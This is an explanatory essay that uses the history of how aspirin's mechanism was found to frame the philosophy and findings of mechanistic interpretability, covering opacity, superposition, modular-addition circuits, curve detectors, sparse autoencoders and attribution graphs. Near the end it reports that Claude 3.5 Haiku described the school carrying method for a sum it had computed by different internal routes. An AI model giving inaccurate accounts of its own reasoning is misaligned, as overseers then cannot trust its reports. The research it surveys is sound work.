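The German company Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. For about seventy years, doctors knew that it reduced fever, pain and swelling, but nobody could explain how. They still found useful doses by trial and error, and in 1938 two London doctors looked into patients' stomachs through a tube and saw that aspirin could inflame the lining. In the 1950s and 1960s Stewart Adams, a pharmacologist at the British company Boots, looked for a better drug by testing hundreds of compounds on guinea pigs to see which ones kept their skin from reddening under ultraviolet light. This led to ibuprofen, which went on sale in 1969.

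A Californian doctor, Lawrence Craven, even found that aspirin could be used to prevent heart attacks, which is why millions of people now take it. In the 1940s he noticed that patients who chewed aspirin gum after he removed their tonsils bled more than usual. He reasoned that aspirin might prevent the clots that cause heart attacks, gave it to about 8,000 patients, and reported that none of them had a heart attack. He had no comparison group, and few doctors took notice.

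In 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane added aspirin to crushed guinea-pig lung and found that the tissue made less prostaglandin. Prostaglandins raise the body's temperature, make nerve endings more sensitive to pain, and contribute to swelling, but they also protect the stomach lining. This one action therefore explained why aspirin reduces fever, pain and swelling and why it can harm the stomach, effects that nobody had had a reason to connect. It also explained why chemically different drugs such as indomethacin have similar effects, since they reduced prostaglandins too.

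Biochemists could now look for the enzyme that makes prostaglandins and see what aspirin does to it. By 1975 they knew that aspirin permanently disables the enzyme by attaching a small chemical group to it. Most cells soon make more of the enzyme. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, can't, because they have no nucleus, and they use the enzyme to make a substance that causes clumping. Aspirin largely disappears from the blood within a few hours, but its effect on a platelet lasts for the rest of the platelet's roughly ten-day life.

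From this we can calculate the effect of daily doses, which the curve for a single dose does not show. Suppose a small dose disables half of the working enzyme in a person's platelets, and the body replaces a tenth of the platelets every day. If she takes the dose daily, the share of enzyme working before each dose settles at 18 per cent (the solution of a = 0.9 × a/2 + 0.1), and each dose halves it to 9 per cent. If the drug released the enzyme within hours, the share would return to 100 per cent every day. Doctors can therefore prevent clots with a daily dose of 75 to 100 milligrams, which is much less than people take for a headache and does less harm to the stomach.

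Researchers still needed trials to find out whether patients benefited. In a trial of 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks, published in 1988, 9.4 per cent of those who took aspirin for a month died of heart attacks, strokes or related causes within five weeks, compared with 11.8 per cent of those who took a placebo.

In the early 1990s biologists found a second form of the enzyme, which cells make mainly during inflammation. Chemists designed drugs to block only this form, hoping to relieve pain without harming the stomach. One of them, rofecoxib, caused fewer ulcers. But blood vessels use the second form to make a substance that keeps platelets from clumping, and the drug reduced this substance without affecting the platelets' own enzyme. Some pharmacologists had warned of the danger by 1999. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2004, after a trial found that it roughly doubled the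 risk of heart attacks and strokes.

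## Is a trained network the kind of thing that has a mechanism?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years without knowing how it worked, partly because they couldn't see what it did inside a cell. Engineers don't know how most trained networks work either, although they can see everything inside them. Some philosophers think the methods biologists used on cells will work on networks too. Others doubt that a network has the kind of parts a mechanism needs, and some researchers prefer to explain a network by how training shaped it.

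### How a readable network can be opaque

A stairwell light with a switch on each of two floors is on when exactly one switch is up. A very small network can calculate this. Let x and y be 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down:

first unit = x + y

second unit = x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative

output = first unit − 2 × second unit

With one switch up, the units are at 1 and 0 and the output is 1. With both up, they are at 2 and 1 and the output is 0. These three lines describe the network completely, but someone who had not heard about the light would probably have to try all four cases to see what they do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights and constants, and nobody can try every text it might receive. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that one could in principle write such a model as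 a single enormous formula. The formula would be correct, but it would not explain why the model gave a particular answer.

In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined *opacity* for computer simulations, and Zednik (2019) applies his definition to artificial intelligence in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. A system is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its *epistemically relevant elements*. Zednik takes these to be the steps or states she could cite to explain what the system does. In the stairwell network, one such element is the step in which the second unit detects that both switches are up and cancels the output.

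Opacity therefore depends on who is asking and why. Zednik gives the example of a network that estimates the risk of lending someone money. A bank teller who types in an applicant's details needs to know what each field on the form means and that the output represents a risk. An engineer who wants to improve the estimates needs to know which internal variables connect the details with the risk. She can read every weight, but networks often represent abstract properties of their data in ways that don't correspond to single weights. The pupil was a black box because its working parts were hidden, whereas the engineer can see all the network's parts but doesn't know which of them, or which combinations, would answer her question.

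### The case for treating networks as organisms

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms. A network's programmers decide how many layers it has and how it learns, but not what each unit will do. Training produces a division of labour that the programmers usually did not anticipate, so researchers have to discover it by experiment rather than look it up in the design. Kästner and Crook recommend the strategies that Bechtel and his colleagues describe in biology, namely decomposition and localisation, with recomposition as a check.

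Most methods for explaining AI explain one decision at a time. LIME, for example, shows which parts of an input mattered most to a particular answer. Kästner and Crook use CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches pictures with text, to show what such methods miss. If you stick a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label shows that it made the difference, but not why the writing affects the classification more than the fruit does. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding allowed them to explain the mistake and predict similar ones that ordinary reliability tests had not revealed.

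Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, tries to show that networks fit Machamer, Darden and Craver's (2000) definition of a mechanism. In a network that labels photographs, the set-up conditions include the values of the weights. When the network receives a picture, small grids of weights slide over it and pick out patterns, units turn negative sums into zero, and later layers combine the results. The termination condition is a score for each label. The network therefore has entities, activities and an organisation, and it works the same way every time.

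This is true, but it establishes less than it seems to, because almost any computer program would pass. Like Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons, a layer-by-layer description is also correct but tells you little. Rabiza accepts that single units and whole layers are often the wrong parts, as do Kästner and Crook. All three want researchers to look for patterns of activity across many units and for *circuits*, which are connected subsets of the network that carry out an identifiable computation.

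Their shared example is a curve-detecting circuit that a team at OpenAI took apart and then rebuilt by hand. The circuit occupies the first five of the network's 22 layers. It therefore supports Kästner and Crook's method more than their hope for an account of how a network works *as a whole*.

### A machine made of numbers

Unlike a sodium channel, which sits in a membrane, a unit in a network usually isn't a physical object. Rabiza explains that computers simulate networks by multiplying large tables of numbers, and that only rare, specially built chips have a physical component for each unit. An orthodox mechanist could object that a network is a mathematical function, which has no working parts.

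Rabiza answers with an idea from Piccinini, who together with Craver had argued that functional analyses are mechanism sketches. Piccinini considers computation *medium-independent*, meaning that its rules refer only to differences between states. A computation can therefore run in any medium that has enough distinguishable states and parts that respond to them in the right way. Relays, transistors or water valves could all do the stairwell calculation. Carrying oxygen is not medium-independent, because haemoglobin would not be doing its job if it carried another substance in the same pattern.

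On this view, something is a computing mechanism because of what its parts do and how they are organised. Piccinini applies this even to a Turing machine, an imaginary computer in which a device moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The tape and the device have functions, and together they explain the computation, whether or not anybody builds the machine. Rabiza calls trained networks *functional mechanisms* in this sense.

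Rabiza also says explanations of networks are mechanism sketches, because they leave out the hardware. That concedes too much. A sketch gets better as researchers fill in its gaps, but nobody would understand the mistake about the apple better after learning which transistors held the numbers. Rabiza mentions only a few cases where the hardware matters, such as a language model that has to run on a phone.

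Another, more direct answer to the objection is that a researcher can intervene on a running network, though not on an equation. She can stop the network halfway, replace one activation and let the calculation continue. This changes one event and lets her see what follows from it, as Woodward's test for a cause requires. The activation is somewhere in the computer's memory during the intervention, even if the same memory holds another unit's activation a moment later.

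In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) find the situation strange for another reason. Physicists look for mathematics that describes what they observe, but people who study networks already have the mathematics and make observations to understand it. They usually study a network as they would a natural object, by forming hypotheses and running experiments rather than trying to prove theorems.

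### Functions spread over many units

Bechtel and Richardson used the connectionist networks of the time as their example of a system in which localisation fails, because no unit performs a recognisable share of the task. The philosopher Kathleen Creel raised a similar doubt in 2020. People can often understand a program's structure by mapping its subcomponents and their relations, but she thinks such a map is of little use when the subcomponents are as tiny, simple and numerous as a network's units.

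The usual reply is that a part need not be a single unit. Suppose a network has to track whether a picture contains stripes and whether it contains wheels, and training has produced two units that each respond to both.

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 |
| Stripes only | 1 | 2 |
| Wheels only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |

If unit 1 is at 1, the picture may contain either stripes or wheels. If unit 2 is at 1, it may contain both or neither. Yet if you add the two activations, subtract 1 and halve the result, you get 1 for every picture with stripes and 0 for every other picture. The network's next layer can do the same calculation with two weights and a constant. A researcher can also intervene on the stripes alone, by lowering both units by 1. Stripes thus have a definite place in this network, but the place is a combination of units. (Large networks seem to go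 further and represent more properties than they have units.)

There was evidence for this even before Bechtel and Richardson's book. In the 1980s Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained a small network, NETtalk, to pronounce English text. They found that the patterns of activity across its 80 middle units fell into two groups, one for vowels and one for consonants. Someone looking for a single "vowel unit" would have missed these groups. Networks that started from different random weights ended up with quite different weights but much the same groups.

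Biologists have had to accept something similar, since no single cell produces the delay in the fly's motion detector. Kästner and Crook, following Bechtel and Richardson, conclude that decomposability is a matter of degree and that only experiments can show how decomposable a given network is.

The reply creates a problem, because units can be combined in endlessly many ways, and almost any property a researcher thinks of will match some combination. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments you might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word for anything. A combination counts as a part only if changing it has the later effects in the network that the hypothesis predicts.

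Size is a further problem. Kästner and Crook point out that the same pattern often recurs many times in a network, so researchers don't have to examine billions of weights one by one. Rabiza, however, warns that large networks may be non-decomposable in practice, so that mechanistic explanations cover only small pieces of them. He suggests explaining such networks by their overall pattern of connections, an approach Bassett and Bertolero defend for the brain.

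### What exactly needs explaining?

The biologists who explained the pupil, the fly's turning and the daily rhythm started from a response that was stable enough to measure. It is harder to say what a language model does. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave GPT-3 stories used to test whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs, and the model did about as well as nine-year-olds. When another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, made small changes to the stories, such as making a bag transparent so the character could see inside, the model did much worse.

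Kosinski may have found a capacity to reason about beliefs, or a capacity to complete stories of a familiar kind, and the two might have entirely different mechanisms. A higher score from a later model would not settle the question, because the doubt is about what the score measures. Millière and Buckner note that psychologists designed these tests for people and rely on assumptions about how people solve them. The test questions may also have been in the models' training data. GPT-4, for example, did much worse than OpenAI had reported when it was tested on programming problems that were not in its training data.

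If a model passes a test in one wording and fails it in another, the experimenter has left out a variable, as with Ashby's pendulum. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend more behavioural work for this reason. They criticise researchers who treat the study of behaviour as a rival to the study of mechanisms, since biologists usually have to describe a phenomenon before they can look for what produces it. They want experiments that explore odd cases and breakdowns, and that look for behaviour only certain algorithms would produce. Sternberg's finding that "yes" and "no" answers slow down equally is an example of such behaviour.

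Researchers also have to decide whether the phenomenon belongs to one network or to many. Fly researchers can usually assume that T4 cells found in one fly will be present in the next, but Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a behaviour found in one model may be missing from another trained on slightly different data, or even from one that differs only in its initial random weights. They also criticise claims about "language models" based on studies of models trained mostly on English.

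Networks may still have mechanisms, but people who set out to explain "reasoning" in a language model may not yet have a phenomenon to explain. They can choose something narrower and more stable, such as curve detection, but few users of the model want to know how that works.

### Features without names

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally. People may have no concept for some features. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made barely visible changes to many photographs, which caused a network to mistake a dog for a cat, for instance. They labelled each altered photograph as what the network had mistaken it for, and trained a new network on the results. The new network recognised cats in ordinary photographs fairly well, so the changes must have contained real information about what cats look like, though not in a form that anyone can see.

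The philosopher Florian Boge describes a kind of opacity that concerns *what* a network has learned from its data. If what it has learned fits none of our concepts, researchers may find a circuit and still be unable to say what it detects.

Kästner and Crook reply that scientists often lack the right concepts at first and then invent them. Langley had no word for the part of a muscle that responds to nicotine, so he called it the receptive substance. The researchers who studied curve detection borrowed the idea of a recurring wiring pattern, or *motif*, from biologists who study gene networks. Williams and colleagues distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the activity inside the network, from its *content*, which is what that activity stands for. People use "feature" for both. A researcher may be able to identify a vehicle and test what changing it does before she can describe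 its content.

A new word is useful only if its meaning can be stated briefly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, since a good explanation lets people reproduce many observations from a brief description. They add that compression isn't enough, because turning a document into a zip file doesn't help anyone understand it better. They hope trained networks can be explained this way because a network that does well on new examples must have picked up regularities in its data. A network trained on random labels can only memorise them, leaving nothing general to explain.

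This shows that a shorter description of such a network should exist, but not that people could understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this limit. Their *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise, and they say that mechanistic interpretability would be hopeless if it were false. The experiment with the cats suggests that the conjecture may hold for only some of what a network has learned.

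### Complete access

Neuroscientists have used decomposition and localisation on brains for decades and still can't explain most of what brains do. Kästner and Crook expect faster progress with networks, mainly because researchers have much better access to them. The table compares a network with the fly's motion detector, one of the best-understood circuits in any brain.

| | Fly's motion detector | Trained network |
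|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Anatomists traced it from electron-microscope images | The file contains every weight |
| Recording | Some of the cells, with noise | Every unit at once, exactly |
| Intervention | Usually on a whole type of cell, in specially bred flies | On any activation, at any step, by any amount |
| Repetition | In another fly, or in the same fly later | In the same network in exactly the same state |

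Fly researchers waited decades for a way to record from T4 cells, whereas a network researcher can record from any unit in seconds and test a hypothesis on a million inputs overnight. Researchers can also build networks that are easier to study, for instance by keeping calculations linear where this barely harms performance.

However, researchers can have access to every element of a system without knowing which ones are relevant. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed this in 2017 with a simulation of an old microprocessor that has about 3,500 transistors and can run games such as Donkey Kong. They removed one transistor at a time, much as a neuroscientist might destroy cells, and found some whose removal stopped only one of the games. These transistors help with simple operations that the game happens to need, but a researcher who did not know this could easily conclude that they are specialised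 for the game. Jonas and Kording could measure and change everything, but they would not have learned how the chip works from this experiment if they had not already known.

Kästner and Crook say that "we" know a system's training data and weights, but outsiders usually know neither for the models that companies sell. Academic researchers therefore often work on models that have been published in full. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, mentions Pythia, a set of language models trained on a public collection of text, whose makers released copies saved at many points during training. Researchers can use such copies to return to earlier stages of a network's development, which they cannot do with an adult fly.

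### Explaining a network by its training

CLIP's mistake about the apple can also be explained by its training, without looking inside the network. CLIP learned to match pictures from the internet with their text, and many of those pictures presumably contained words that also appeared in the text. Reading labels would therefore have helped it find the right match.

Biderman and colleagues think researchers should ask more questions of this kind. In their view, most mechanistic interpretability describes which computations a finished network performs but doesn't explain why they developed. Researchers often find a circuit in a single model without checking whether it exists in a larger one or at an earlier stage of training. A theory of training would apply to every network the training produces. Biderman and colleagues would measure progress by whether people can predict a network's properties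 early, correct its course during training, and eventually design training that produces the properties they want. They warn, though, that a curve fitted to past training runs could predict a property without showing what causes it, which is the same defect the pupil's curve had.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) believe that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, which they call *learning mechanics*. They compare a network's changing weights to an object moving under forces. Like the theory of gases, learning mechanics would mostly describe averages and not follow each weight.

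Part of their evidence comes from networks simple enough for mathematicians to solve. The smallest example with two layers has two weights in series, a and b, so it multiplies its input by u = ab. Suppose the correct multiplier, which reflects how strong a pattern in the data is, is s. If a and b start out equal and training continuously reduces the squared error, u changes according to

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

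The factor u appears because changing one weight has little effect while the other is still small. The table compares a strong pattern (s = 4) with a weak one (s = 1). Each is learned by its own pair of weights, and u starts at 0.001 for both.

| Training time | Strong pattern learned | Weak pattern learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 1% |
| 2 | almost 100% | 5% |
| 4 | almost 100% | 75% |
| 6 | almost 100% | 99% |

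The network learns the strong pattern first. It seems to learn nothing about the weak one for a long time, then improves quickly. With one weight instead of two, the rule would be du/dt = s − u, and both patterns would reach any given percentage at almost the same time, so the order of learning comes from having two layers. This is an explanation because it shows what would happen if the network were different, and it doesn't mention a circuit.

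The theory also helps engineers choose a *learning rate*, which sets how much the weights change at each step. If they follow the theory when scaling a network's settings with its size, they can find a good learning rate on a small network and use it for a large one.

Simon and colleagues say that the main obstacle to understanding training is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*", because nothing about the process is hidden. By Humphreys's definition, however, complexity can make a process opaque even if nothing is hidden. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) identifies three properties that training shares with complex natural systems such as the weather: small initial differences can have large effects later, the process feeds back on itself, and the effect of one factor depends on the others. A network's training may therefore be no simpler to understand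 than the finished network.

Biderman and colleagues criticize most mechanistic interpretability, but explaining a network by its training and explaining it by its circuits are rival approaches only if they answer the same question. In Salmon's terms, an account of training is etiological and an account of circuits is constitutive. Knowing how the kidney evolved doesn't tell you how it filters blood, and knowing that CLIP learned from captioned pictures doesn't tell you which units to change to make it ignore labels. But an engineer about to train the next version may learn more from the history. Simon and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and their own theory to physics, and expect each to help the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes one way this can happen, in which researchers compare saved copies of a network to decide between competing accounts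 of its mechanism.

A 2026 taxonomy, *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, classifies explanations by their level of organisation, their mode of analysis, the period of time they cover and how widely they generalise. It applies this scheme to research on *in-context learning*, in which a language model picks up a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. It also covers research on *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and begins to do well on new ones only after much more training. In-context learning happens inside a finished network, so a constitutive explanation can describe the whole process. Grokking is a change that takes place during training. Researchers can find out how the final network solves the task by taking it apart, but this won't explain why the network took so long to do well on new examples.

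## What has been found inside trained networks?

One of the most fully explained trained networks is a tiny one that showed grokking and does only one kind of sum. In larger networks, researchers have explained particular abilities, such as detecting curves, and how a language model arrived at particular answers.

### Adding on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. Clock times work the same way with 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. The network was a *transformer*, the kind behind language models. In a transformer, a step called *attention* moves information between positions in the input, and layers of ordinary units then process it. They trained it on 30 per cent of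 the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, it got nearly all the others right too.

The method it had learned is easier to follow with 7 numbers than with 113. Place the numbers 0 to 6 around a circle, a seventh of a turn apart. The network represents each number by the coordinates of its point, which are the cosine and sine of its angle. To add 5 and 4, it adds their angles, and 9/7 of a turn ends at the same point as 2/7. It can do this with coordinates alone, because

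cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and a similar rule holds for the sine. The network then gives every possible answer c a score, which is highest if c lies at the point it has reached:

score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and p is the modulus. The frequency k sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are, for example two sevenths of a turn when k = 2. The table gives the scores for 5 + 4 with three frequencies.

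| Answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Every wrong answer scores fairly well at one frequency, but only the correct answer scores well at all three. With 113 numbers and k = 1 alone, the correct answer would score 1 and the answers on either side of it 0.998. The trained network mainly used five of the 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

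Nanda and colleagues fitted this formula to the network's scores for every answer to every sum, and it accounted for 95 per cent of their variation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores sharply raised the network's error. Error fell by 70 per cent when they removed everything except the five frequencies, so the other components were slightly harmful. In the main layer, 433 of the 512 units each followed a simple formula with a single frequency. Replacing those units' activations with the formula's values raised the error by only 3 per cent and did not reduce the number of correct answers.

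This explanation covers everything the network does, though less exactly for the other 79 units. It also helped explain the grokking, because the researchers could look for the important frequencies at earlier points in training. The circuit had developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the network was still doing badly on new sums. The memorised answers faded only after that, and performance jumped. Training included a penalty on large weights, which favours the circuit because it needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without this penalty or something similar, grokking did not occur. But Nanda and colleagues could not have predicted when the jump would come, and they warn that their analysis took a lot of manual work for one small network with one task.

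### Clocks and pizzas

A small change to a network's design can lead it to learn a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two networks to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to give both numbers equal weight. Both placed the numbers on circles and learned to add. The first used the method above, called the Clock, which has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Ordinary attention makes that possible, but the second network had no easy way to do it.

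It averaged them instead. Draw the points for two numbers on the circle and mark the midpoint between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. The region around each line looks like a pair of opposite pizza slices, hence the name Pizza. For each frequency, the score is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

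The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. The next table gives the correct answer's score for three sums that equal 2 modulo 7, with k = 1.

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 + 4 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 6 + 3 | 1 | 0.22 |

The Pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle because their midpoint is near the centre, where all the lines meet. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies, since two numbers opposite each other on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the second network only one circle, it got 33 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91 per cent.

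They could tell the methods apart because the network's scores contain more information than its answers. With one circle left, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the second network's scores. The Clock formula accounted for about 75 per cent, which is high for a formula that is wrong about how this network combines its inputs. If only the midpoint matters, a small change to one number's coordinates should affect the scores just as the same change to the other number's would. They tested this on a scale where 1 means identical effects, and the network with fixed attention measured 0.99 and the one with ordinary attention 0.33.

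Other networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, or did not arrange the numbers in circles at all. As the researchers varied the number of units and the strength of attention, the method the networks usually learned changed abruptly.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these methods are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a set, and only 10 is in both sets. A prime number such as 113 can't be split into factors like this, but a network can narrow the possibilities in a similar way with frequencies.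 In the first table above, 2 is the only answer with a positive score for all three values of k. The answers with positive scores are 1, 2 and 3 for k = 1; 2, 5 and 6 for k = 2; and 0, 2 and 4 for k = 3.

Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies needs to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, so each doubling of the modulus adds roughly the same number of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this in Clocks, Pizzas and simpler networks. They also recount the failure of an earlier proposal that a single algorithm covers both modular addition and the combining of permutations (ways to reorder a list). Other researchers took apart networks trained on permutations and found a different method. McCracken and colleagues think their own account fits both tasks, but they leave the general claim as a conjecture.

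Whether a Clock and a Pizza have the same mechanism depends on how much detail the question calls for, as with the different circuits that perform normalisation in the brain. The shared algorithm explains why both work and roughly how many frequencies they need, but it doesn't show that 6 + 3 is harder than 1 + 1 for only one of the networks.

Circles also appear in a very different kind of network, an image generator trained to add numbers given as pictures. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that the network represents the numbers with periodic features and combines these features using the same trigonometric rules.

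### Ten units that detect curves

InceptionV1, which Google researchers published in 2014, sorts photographs into a thousand categories, such as breeds of dog. None of the categories is "curve", but training produced units that respond to curves. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied ten of these units in one layer, each tuned to curves at a particular angle. Kästner and Crook take these units' circuit as their main example.

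The photographs that excited one of these units most included many clocks, so the researchers tested whether it was a clock detector. They drew artificial curves and varied one property at a time, as physiologists do when studying cells in the visual cortex. These simple drawings excited the unit by up to 24 standard deviations above its average response to photographs. It responded to curves of many sizes and any colour, whether or not the shape was filled in. Angles excited it less, and its response grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc. When they rotated a curve, one unit's response faded as another's grew.

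Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly the unit had responded to each. Nearly all the strongest responses were to curves, but strong responses are rare. Weighted by strength, clear and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the unit's total activity. The researchers attributed the rest to noise and to curves Cammarata had missed, some of which became visible when they highlighted the parts of the picture that had activated the unit. They may be right, but if the unit's responses are used to correct the labels, the labels are no longer an independent check on the unit. The artificial curves are better evidence because the researchers knew exactly what they had drawn.

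Some results did not fit the simple description. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could change a unit's response by several standard deviations. The units also responded more to curves with short lines sticking out at right angles, like the marks around a clock's rim. The researchers list several possible reasons for this but favour none.

They then traced the connections back to the pixels. As Kästner and Crook describe it, units in the first layers detect edges, later ones combine edges into lines and rough curves, and the ten units combine those into curves. The circuit has about 50,000 weights and constants. To test their description, the researchers wrote a small program that used it to fill in the weights of an empty network, without any training. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) report in *Curve Circuits* that the hand-built units responded to drawn curves much as the trained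 ones did, across a range of sizes and angles.

Goldbeter's model of the fly's clock had also passed such a test, even though it was missing parts. The hand-built circuit is better evidence than his equations in one respect, because its makers set its weights to match what they had found in the trained network. But it contains only about 1 per cent of InceptionV1's weights, and it does not explain how later layers use curves to tell dog breeds apart. The researchers had expected to understand the ten units in a week but took months, though they note that learning roughly what a group of units does is much quicker.

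### More features than units

A feature is often represented by a weighted combination of several units, like the stripes in the earlier two-unit example. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay from the project that studied the curve detectors, calls this combination a *direction*. In language models, most units respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

One likely reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a network has two units and has to keep track of three properties of a text: whether it is about DNA, whether it is in Hebrew, and whether it is a legal contract. It can give them three directions a third of a turn apart. To read a property back, a later layer multiplies each unit's activation by that property's coordinate for the unit, adds the results, and turns a negative total into zero. (In this example,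 the two units themselves may be negative.)

| What the text is | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | DNA reading | Hebrew reading | Contract reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About DNA | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| In Hebrew | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A contract | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| About DNA and in Hebrew | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arrangement works perfectly if a text has only one of the properties, gives weaker readings if it has two, and fails if it has all three. So a network can save units this way if the properties, like these three, rarely occur together. But a researcher who looked only at unit 2 would see it rise for Hebrew and fall for contracts, and would struggle to tell what the unit was for.

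A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that tries to recover the separate features. It takes in the activations of a layer, converts them into a much longer list of numbers, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Its training reduces this total:

(rebuilt activations − original activations)² + λ × (sum of the numbers in the list)

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second favours lists in which most numbers are zero, so that each text is described by a few features. The constant λ sets the balance between them. If λ is too high, the list loses information, and if it is too low, so many features are active at once that the list is as hard to read as the original units.

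In 2023 researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied the method to a small language model and broke down the activity of a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features. Some of these responded specifically to DNA sequences, Hebrew text or legal language. This gave researchers a list of candidate parts, but did not explain how the model used them to produce its next word.

According to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), sparse autoencoders also revealed curve-detecting features that researchers had missed by examining units one at a time. Some of these features were spread over several units. In the original study of curves, researchers had noticed gaps in the range of angles that their ten units covered.

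### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a related method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study how features work together in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced the model's ordinary units with 30 million features trained to reproduce what those units contribute to later layers. For a given text, they could then draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features were active and how strongly each one affected the others and the output. They removed the least important features from the graph and grouped similar ones by hand.

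One text was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". The model could have gone from Dallas to Texas and then to its capital, or it could have linked Dallas directly with Austin because the two names often occur together in its training data. The graph contained both routes. In the longer one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features that promote naming a capital to make "Austin" the most likely next word.

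A graph of the substitute shows only how the original model might work. Lindsey and colleagues therefore changed these groups of features in the original model.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "name a capital" hardly changes, and the model gives another state's capital |
| Suppress "capital" | "Name a capital" weakens, and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "name a capital" | The model gives a word that is not a capital |
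| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers had found the features for California by giving the model a similar sentence about Oakland. The last result is the most persuasive because it depends on a specific prediction about an intermediate step that appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers could change which U.S. state the model represented without changing the request for a capital, whereas Sternberg could divide his subjects' task into steps but could not intervene on one step and leave the next alone.

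### Sums in a language model

Lindsey and colleagues also studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general-purpose language model. For 36 + 59, they found two routes working in parallel. One estimated the answer as roughly 92. The other worked out the last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. They found no sign of that method in the graph, which suggests that a model's account of its own workings is a poor substitute for examining them directly.

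The same last-digit feature was active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one, the model had to supply the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It predicted 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This makes it more likely that the feature is a working part of the model, because it had the same function in a setting where nobody had been looking for it.

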